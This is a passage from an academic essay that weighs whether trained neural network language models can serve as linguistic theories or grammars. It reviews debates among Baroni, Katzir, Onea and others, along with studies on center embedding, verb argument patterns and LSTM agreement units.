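Dupre restricts his conclusion to the computational level, one of three levels of description that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level describes what task a system performs and what information it uses. The algorithmic level describes the steps, and the implementational level describes the physical machinery. A calculator and a child with a pencil may both be adding, but they take different steps and have different machinery. Dupre places linguistic theory at the computational level. He accepts that we might learn from networks how people acquire competence or how the brain realizes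 it.

Baroni presents networks as models of competence, so the objection about competence applies to him even though he calls networks "algorithmic" theories. He does not tie that word to Marr, and he applies it to symbolic grammars as well. His definition of a grammar is very close to what Dupre says a network could learn at best, namely which strings are acceptable. Dupre could therefore agree that a trained network is a grammar in Baroni's sense but deny that it is one in his own.

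Baroni could instead defend networks as theories at Marr's algorithmic level, but he would then need to show that people process sentences by something like the same steps as an LSTM or a Transformer. Matching people's judgments would not be enough, because different steps can produce the same judgments.

A better defence is that the gap may be smaller than Dupre believes. Dupre says his conclusion depends on mainstream generative grammar being roughly right, and he notes that other schools keep their structures much closer to the words people say. One of these is Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, and Baroni cites a textbook from that school alongside Chomsky for his definition of a grammar. If that school is right, a system that predicts acceptability well has a better chance of resembling the grammar in speakers' heads.

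Grindrod argues that linguistics should study language as a public, social object as well as the psychology of individual speakers, and that a language model can be a scientific model of that object. He thinks patterns in what people say and write are worth studying for their own sake. Dupre's argument does not apply to this position, because he sets aside non-psychological views of linguistics in a note at the start. For Grindrod's purposes, it also does not matter that a model was trained on far more language than any child could hear, since nobody is proposing it as a model of a child. But this falls short of what Baroni wanted, because he offered networks as theories of what a speaker knows, and a good model of written Italian need not be such a theory.

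### Time to think

Katzir's other main argument in 2023 concerned center embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. Most people who hear *The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang* cannot say at first what the mouse did. Given more time, they often work out that it sang. The best explanation, according to Katzir, is that they knew the rule all along but ran short of working memory. He argues that a language model has no such division between knowledge of the rules and the memory needed to apply them, so its mistakes reflect errors in its knowledge.

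Katzir tried the sentence on GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 already seemed to handle such cases. GPT-3.5 answered that the sentence was nonsensical and that nobody could determine what the mouse or the cat did. He told it to think a bit longer, and it gave the same answer. Katzir applies the argument to Gulordava's agreement results too. People and networks may make similar errors, but people will often correct theirs when they reread the sentence.

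Katzir's argument was not directed at Baroni, whose chapter he lists among fruitful uses of language models in cognitive science. He contrasts the chapter with Piantadosi's claim that the models are good theories of human cognition. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because the chapter asks linguists to treat networks as theories, though Baroni never calls them better than generative ones. If Katzir's argument is sound, it counts against networks as theories of competence regardless of who proposes them.

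The GPT-3.5 experiment was a weak test of the argument because the model replied almost at once both times, and telling it to think longer did not make it write out any steps. Reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024, do write out steps before they answer. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested several on sentences with one to six embedded clauses. Half the sentences describe likely events. The other half have their verbs swapped so that common sense doesn't help, as in *The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail*. The table gives results on these implausible sentences for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer immediately or reason first.

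| Percentage correct, implausible sentences | 1 clause | 3 clauses | 6 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did what, immediate answer | 95.4 | 66.9 | 43.0 |
| Who did what, after reasoning | 99.2 | 93.4 | 91.9 |
| Causes and consequences, immediate answer | 51.2 | 29.4 | 15.6 |
| Causes and consequences, after reasoning | 58.3 | 79.2 | 60.8 |

Most of Claude's errors on deeply embedded sentences disappear when the model is given room to reason. In this respect they resemble the human errors from which Katzir infers a limit on performance. Without reasoning, the three models in the study fell from about 80% correct with one clause to between 24% and 52% with six. In *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, a lecture from January, Katzir (2026) still holds that there is "no evidence for difficulty" in language models and that their errors are errors of competence. These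 results count against both claims.

These results do not prove that Claude has a grammar separate from its processing limits. It may have treated each sentence as a puzzle, pairing nouns with verbs from the inside out, as a student might after a linguistics class. People with a pencil may do the same, so this doubt applies to the human evidence too. To settle it, researchers would have to find out whether quick and slow answers draw on the same knowledge. The study also leaves the human side of the comparison open, since its pilot had 24 volunteers and eight sentences and did not test whether extra time helped them. Finally, the study measured comprehension, whereas Baroni's definition concerns acceptability.

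A smaller study did test acceptability. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini the string *The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John*, which has three subjects but only two verbs. The model accepted it. When they asked for a tree diagram, it added a second *met*. English readers often overlook the missing verb in such sentences too, but o3-mini was running at its highest reasoning setting, and a person who counted the verbs would probably have noticed. This gives Katzir some support, but it is only one sentence from an admittedly unsystematic test. Developers have released much stronger models since, so neither study's error rates show what networks can do now.

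### The fuzzy lexicon

Baroni himself expected symbolic grammars to handle recursion better, and networks to better handle the fuzzy knowledge that speakers have about words. His examples include phrases whose meaning is only partly predictable from their parts, and words whose meanings change over time. He admitted that most of the work he cited in support concerned an older technique, which represents a word's meaning by the contexts it appears in. He also knew of no study that used networks to explore constructions tied to particular words.

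A natural test is which verbs can appear in which sentence patterns. English speakers say both *The ball rolled* and *Someone rolled the ball*. They also say *The man laughed*, but they reject *Someone laughed the man* and say *Someone made the man laugh* instead. The boundary is gradual, and verbs with similar meanings tend to behave alike. In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) asked GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) to rate both causative patterns on a five-point scale for a set of English verbs, and compared its ratings with those of 48 students at the University of Liverpool.

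The correlation between model and students, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.84 for the pattern with *made* and 0.90 for the direct pattern, as in *Someone rolled the ball*. It was 0.92 for the difference between a verb's two ratings, which is the fairest measure because it cancels out any general dislike of rare verbs.

Ambridge and Blything conclude that language models are the leading theory of this part of language. Their claim is stronger than Baroni's, and they do not cite him. They object that most alternatives make no numerical predictions. Statistical preemption, from construction grammar, comes close. It predicts that the more often learners hear *made the man laugh* where they might have expected *laughed the man*, the worse the second sounds. But the theory does not settle whether *She laughed him out of town* counts as a use of the direct pattern. A linguist has to decide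 such questions before calculating anything from it, whereas the language model required no such decisions.

The correlations are impressive, but the paper reports no other model's score on the same verbs, so they do not show that this model does better than its rivals. Ambridge's earlier, much simpler models also correlated well with human ratings, although he had to supply them with hand-counted data and the relevant features of verb meaning.

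A further test used invented verbs, which could not have appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI had withdrawn the first model by then, so Ambridge and Blything used a related one, davinci-002. They defined three new verbs as ways of laughing, falling and disappearing, and the model favoured the *made* pattern for all of them, as English speakers do. But they included no invented verb that ought to allow the direct pattern, such as one for a way of rolling, so a model that favoured *made* for every new verb would also have passed. This is a real possibility, because the three scores were almost identical, at 75.5, 75.6 and 75.5 out of 100.

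Danny Fox and Roni Katzir replied in the same issue of *Theoretical Linguistics*. In a passage that Müller quotes in *Large Language Models* (2025), they argue that the best theories of human language distinguish competence from performance and correctness from likelihood, and account for facts such as constituency, the grouping of words into units. Constituency is why English speakers can say *Talk to Kim, John will* but not *Talk to, John will Kim*. Fox and Katzir conclude that because language models cannot derive these properties, the models are not a scientific theory at all.

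Müller also denies that language models are theories, but he objects that this argument would disqualify real theories too. Some construction grammarians reject the distinction between competence and performance, and he thinks they are mistaken, but they still have a theory. Missing such a distinction would make a theory wrong, but it would still be a theory. Fox and Katzir's list also doesn't undermine the verb correlations, since a model could lack every property on it and still predict which verbs people accept in which pattern.

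That is roughly the division of labour Baroni proposed, but the two parts are hard to separate. *The man that the clown amused left* is grammatical, while *The man that the clown laughed left* is not. To predict this, a grammar needs both the structural information that *the man* is the object of the embedded verb and the lexical information that *laughed* does not take that kind of object. If symbolic theories supply one part and networks the other, neither is a complete grammar by Baroni's definition, and he does not explain how to combine them.

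## Does a network that predicts also explain?

Suppose a network correctly predicted whether speakers would accept each English sentence. By Baroni's definition, it would be an excellent grammar of English, but many generative linguists would reply that it explained nothing about the language.

### Ptolemy's epicycles

Kodner and colleagues develop this reply against Piantadosi. They compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and had each planet move on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger circle. Astronomers matched their observations very well by adding and adjusting circles, and at first their match was better than that of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre. But Copernicus was closer to the truth, and later astronomers built a simpler explanation on his system.

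The generativist critics use agreement as their example of an explanation. In Minimalism, the current version of Chomsky's theory, the grammar copies the subject's person, number and gender onto the verb, and sentence structure limits which noun it can copy from. This explains why *I say she walks* is grammatical and *I say she walk* is not. It also predicts that no language makes its verbs agree with whichever noun comes third. The same principles explain why *I think she loves herself* is fine and *I think she loves myself* is not, since a reflexive pronoun has to match the closest eligible noun in the structure. We learn nothing about reflexives or other languages from the fact that a network gives *walks* a higher probability than *walk*.

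The comparison with Ptolemy supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. Ptolemy's system was a theory, even though it was false, so a network that resembled it would still be a theory of language, but a poor one. The agreement example is a stronger objection because it shows linguists using a theory to get from one fact to others, which nobody can do with a bare list of probabilities.

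Kodner and colleagues also object that commercial models make for bad science. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture or training data, and companies keep changing their products, so outsiders cannot replicate results. This is a fair complaint about Piantadosi, who relied on ChatGPT, but not about Baroni, who worked with an LSTM that other researchers could download. It also has less force now than in 2023. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, non-profit groups have released the language models Pythia and OLMo, whose whole training process is public.

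### Three reasons for saying no

Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025) reply directly to Baroni in *No*, part of the Italian exchange, where they quote both of his claims and reject them. They ask the reader to imagine a sealed box, perhaps a gift from aliens, that always predicts the next day's weather correctly but can't be opened without destroying it. They think nobody would seriously call the box a theory of meteorology, because a theory has to give people some understanding.

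Onea and colleagues see the same problem in language models. We understand fairly well how a model turns words into lists of numbers, and how attention weighs these against each other. But the model then puts the result through layers of arithmetic that mean nothing to a human reader. They compare this to a linguist who builds a sentence structure by explicit steps, applies an unknown function F to it, and always gets the right answer. F's success would prove that the problem has a solution, but not that people can understand it.

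The weather box is a misleading comparison, however, because researchers can read every number in a network, switch off one unit and run the same sentence again. Baroni had conceded that symbolic theories are easier to inspect, but he pointed to rapid progress in methods for analysing networks. How opaque a network is depends partly on how much people have studied it.

Onea and colleagues argue that, by Baroni's reasoning, an English speaker would be a theory of English. A child's untrained brain would be the general theory, and an adult, who can tell us which sentences are acceptable, would be the grammar.

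The objection that a speaker would also count as a theory succeeds against Baroni's definition as he worded it, because the definition mentions only what a system can predict. He could answer that a network's equations and weights are all written down, whereas nobody can write down everything about a speaker. But a printout of billions of weights would be no easier to understand than the speaker is. He could also say that a theory must be capable of being wrong, and that a speaker cannot be wrong about her own English. But she can be wrong about her neighbour's English, and she is still not a theory of it. Baroni needs a further condition about what people understand of the system.

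Their remaining reason is that models are too unlike people to teach us much about human language. Models need far more text than a child hears, very different designs perform about equally well, and the models they had in mind lacked vision, although many newer ones process images. If this is right, a model is a bad theory of human language, but it could still be a theory. The argument is also in tension with itself, because Onea and colleagues are "quite certain" that models work differently from people, yet they add that we know too little about the brain to tell whether any given model mirrors it.

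They concede that if researchers studied a model and found rules for how it makes its predictions and when it goes wrong, those rules would be a theory of language, though only of language as that model has it. This brings them closer to Baroni than their title suggests.

### A prediction from inside the network

Baroni himself had complained that linguists lacked this kind of knowledge. He writes that a good theory should predict patterns that nobody has explored yet, as syntacticians' theories have done for the order of adverbs and adjectives. Researchers mostly test whether networks have learned familiar facts, which he calls a "sanity check". To get new predictions, they would have to work out which internal parts of a network cause its behaviour.

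His example is a 2019 study he did with Yair Lakretz and other colleagues. They switched off the 1,300 units of Gulordava's English network one at a time and found the two that carry a subject's number. Without the plural unit, accuracy on sentences like *the boys near the car greet the guy* fell from 92% to 48%, about chance. Without the singular unit, accuracy on sentences like *the boy near the cars greets the guy* fell from 87% to 54%. Removing either unit had little effect when the verb directly followed its subject, because other units register the number of the most recent word marked as singular or plural.

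An LSTM unit updates its memory C at each word t by a simple rule:

Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × Nₜ

N is the new information, and f and i are gates with values between 0 and 1. When the subject arrives, i rises toward 1 and the unit stores the subject's number. From then until the verb, i stays low and f stays near 1, so the unit keeps that number and other nouns have little effect on it.

This mechanism can handle only one subject at a time. Baroni considers a sentence with two, *The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired*:

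| After the word | Long-distance mechanism holds | Short-distance units hold | Prediction for the next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| kid | singular, from *kid* | singular, from *kid* | |
| dogs | singular, from *kid* | plural, from *dogs* | |
| toy | singular, from *kid* | singular, from *toy* | *likes* (wrong) |
| like | singular, from *kid* | plural, from *like* | *is* (right) |

So the network should get the inner verb wrong and the outer verb right. Someone who knew nothing about the units would probably expect the reverse, because *kid* is much further from its verb than *dogs* is.

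In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested the prediction in Italian. They trained 19 more copies of Gulordava's Italian network from different random starting points. In all 20 networks, switching off at most three units was enough to reduce subject-verb agreement to chance when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb.

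They then compared several kinds of sentence. Gulordava's network made almost no errors when one agreement ended before the next began, as in the Italian for *The son says that the friend next to the boy knows*. In sentences like *The son that the boy observes avoids*, where the inner subject and verb are adjacent, it made many errors on the inner verb but still did better than chance. The hardest type was *The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids*. When the two subjects in such a sentence differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb and better than chance on the outer one.

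Baroni attributes the mistake on the inner verb to *toy*, the nearest noun. There is evidence that *kid*, the outer subject, also contributes. Errors were most frequent when the two subjects differed in number, which Lakretz and colleagues attribute to interference from the outer subject's stored number. Because *toy* and *kid* are both singular in Baroni's sentence, we can't use it to distinguish between the two explanations.

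The team also showed such sentences to 61 Italian students, one word every half second, and asked them to press a key when they noticed a mistake. In some sentences, one of the two verbs had the wrong form. Like the network, the students missed more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance where the network fell below it.

For Baroni, this suggests that people may also track number with a small, specialized mechanism. The evidence is weak, because a reader still has two subjects to match with verbs at the inner verb, but only one at the outer verb. Any memory in which items are sometimes confused would produce the same pattern. People also seem to have a way to track both agreements, which the LSTM lacks, and generativists most want to explain this ability to handle nested structure. Still, the study shows that Baroni's programme can work, because the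 researchers described part of a network in plain terms and derived a surprising prediction about people from that description.

The work took about four years, and by the end many engineers considered the LSTM obsolete. Kodner and colleagues object to this, asking why anyone would try to explain the human mind by studying a series of opaque artefacts that soon go out of use. The prediction does not necessarily apply to Transformers, because attention lets them look back at both subjects.

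### Syntax inside Transformers

Researchers now intervene on Transformers in a similar way. *You Can't Fight in Here!* cites a 2025 study in which Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald altered part of a network's internal state and found structure shared by English filler-gap constructions, in which a word appears away from the place where we interpret it, like *what* in *What did the kid break?* Generative linguists have long analysed many such constructions as products of one operation. If a network handles them with shared parts without being taught this analysis, that is some evidence that the linguists grouped them correctly. But the same article warns that a sufficiently flexible method of analysis can find structure that is not there.

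Knowledge of syntax in the language model BERT seems to be spread over many parts of the model, which makes it harder to state as a theory. The philosophers Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, quote a 2020 study by Christopher Manning and colleagues, who looked for grammatical links between words in BERT's attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention. The best single head found 34.5% of the links, while a simple fixed pattern found 26.3%. Some heads specialized in particular relations and did much better on those.

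### Measuring an explanation

In *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, Chesi (2025) complains that generativists demand "genuine explanation" without saying how to measure it. He argues that a system with no explicit rules at one level may still be intelligible at another. Minimalists look for simplicity in abstract operations that build sentences, while neural network researchers of the 1980s looked for it in the units and their connections.

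Chesi proposes to compare theories by their length. He takes an example from Chomsky, who considered two small grammars:

- G1: X → Y W B and X → Y W
- G2: X → B W Y and X → Y W

Y W stands for *read the book*, and B for *in the library*. The grammars have the same number of rules and symbols, but Chomsky says that only G1 gives a genuine explanation, because it captures that B is optional. Chesi points out that G1 can be shortened to the single rule X → Y W (B) because its rules share a beginning, which G2's rules do not. Comparing length is therefore enough to favor G1, without a separate idea of genuine explanation.

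This standard is clearer than those most critics offer, but it does not obviously favour networks. A list of billions of weights is a very long theory. It would become short only if somebody found a compact description of what the weights do, as Lakretz's team did for a few units.

Chesi and his colleagues have also tried starting from a principle that linguists already understand. For the 2024 BabyLM competition, they trained a small network on speech to children. They had built into it a version of Merge, the Minimalist operation that combines two items, such as *scolds* and *Bill*, into one unit. The network barely reached the baseline on BLiMP, but it was consistent. Within groups of sentence pairs that tested the same phenomenon, it made the same kind of choice, grammatical or ungrammatical, over 80% of the time. Chesi sees promise in this consistency, but it also means that the network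 was often consistently wrong, so its intelligible design did not lead to good predictions.

### Explaining what is possible

Ladyman and Nefdt lean towards rejecting Baroni's claim that networks are theories, but they set it aside and ask whether language models are good scientific models, which need not contain a mechanism. Kepler described the planets' orbits without any account of the forces behind them. But his model implies that Venus must show a full set of phases, like the Moon, because its orbit lies inside the Earth's. The model therefore describes some of what must happen as well as what astronomers have observed. Ladyman and Nefdt think language models capture some structure of this kind in language, and place them somewhere between Ptolemy's model and Kepler's.

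The example of Kepler's model answers Kodner's suggestion that a system without a mechanism can only fit data. But an astronomer could work out the phases of Venus from that model by hand, whereas a linguist usually has to run a sentence through a language model to find out what it predicts.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) argues that Kodner and Piantadosi both treat explanation as all or nothing. Suzuki and Sugawara distinguish a how-possibly explanation, which shows one way something could come about, from a how-actually explanation, which identifies the way it does. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is a how-possibly explanation. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved those that had too few neighbours of their own kind. Segregated areas formed even when the rule required only about a third of a counter's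 neighbours to match it. The model undermines the belief that only strong prejudice could produce segregation, though it does not show why any real city is segregated.

If a network learns a linguistic pattern without some constraint that generativists consider necessary, we have reason to doubt that the constraint is necessary. Suzuki and Sugawara cite a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues, in which Transformers learned to make verbs agree across a distance even though their training data contained no examples of this.

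To provide a how-actually explanation, a model would have to take in the same kind of input as people, predict their behaviour broadly, and correspond to the brain in its internal workings. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current models fall short, for instance by underestimating how hard people find sentences with misleading beginnings. In a 2021 study, language models predicted much of the brain's response to sentences, but in a later reanalysis, simple factors such as sentence length and word position accounted for a good part of this success.

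How-possibly explanation suits the dispute over Piantadosi better than it suits Baroni's proposal. It can avoid Baroni's objection to blank-slate arguments if researchers test one specific constraint at a time and allow for the network's own biases. But Baroni wanted theories of what speakers actually know. Lakretz's experiment on Italian students was a step towards such a theory because it tested whether people share the network's mechanism.

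### Informing theories without replacing them

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) treat networks as model systems, in which researchers can study how something might learn and represent a language. They reject both the view that language models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that such models make it obsolete. In their reply to commentators, they add that linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know.

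Futrell and Mahowald borrow the idea of a "real pattern" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although they may never have thought about it and may have nothing in their brains that corresponds to this one belief. We can still predict what they will say by attributing the belief to them. Futrell and Mahowald think grammatical structure may be real in this sense, in brains and in networks, even if neither contains a circuit that implements it exactly.

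If Futrell and Mahowald are right, a linguistic theory can help to explain a network, and a network can suggest changes to a theory. But this makes the network something for linguists to explain, as Onea and colleagues say it should be, and abandons Baroni's claim that the trained network is itself the grammar. Some generativists distrust even this compromise. Jeffrey Heinz, who co-wrote with Kodner and Payne the reply to Piantadosi, argues in a commentary with Jon Rawski that Futrell and Mahowald's "centrism is an illusion".

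Some linguists who deny that networks are theories also reject Chomsky's claims about innateness. Müller, for example, holds that linguists had long known, without help from language models, that those claims were flawed. He does not think the models refute them, because the models differ from human brains in many ways, but he allows that the models' success makes the claims less plausible. He also expects the models to be of limited use for generalizing across languages, which was the aim of Kodner and colleagues' account of agreement.

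In his chapter, Baroni leaves open whether a theory based on networks has to be a network. He mentions Optimality Theory, a symbolic theory by Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky that drew on ideas about how a simple neural network might implement linguistic constraints. He suggests that the gates of an LSTM or the attention of a Transformer might likewise inspire a symbolic theory that uses operations for storing and retrieving information instead of trees. Linguists could write down such a theory and reason from it, so the objection about opacity would not apply.
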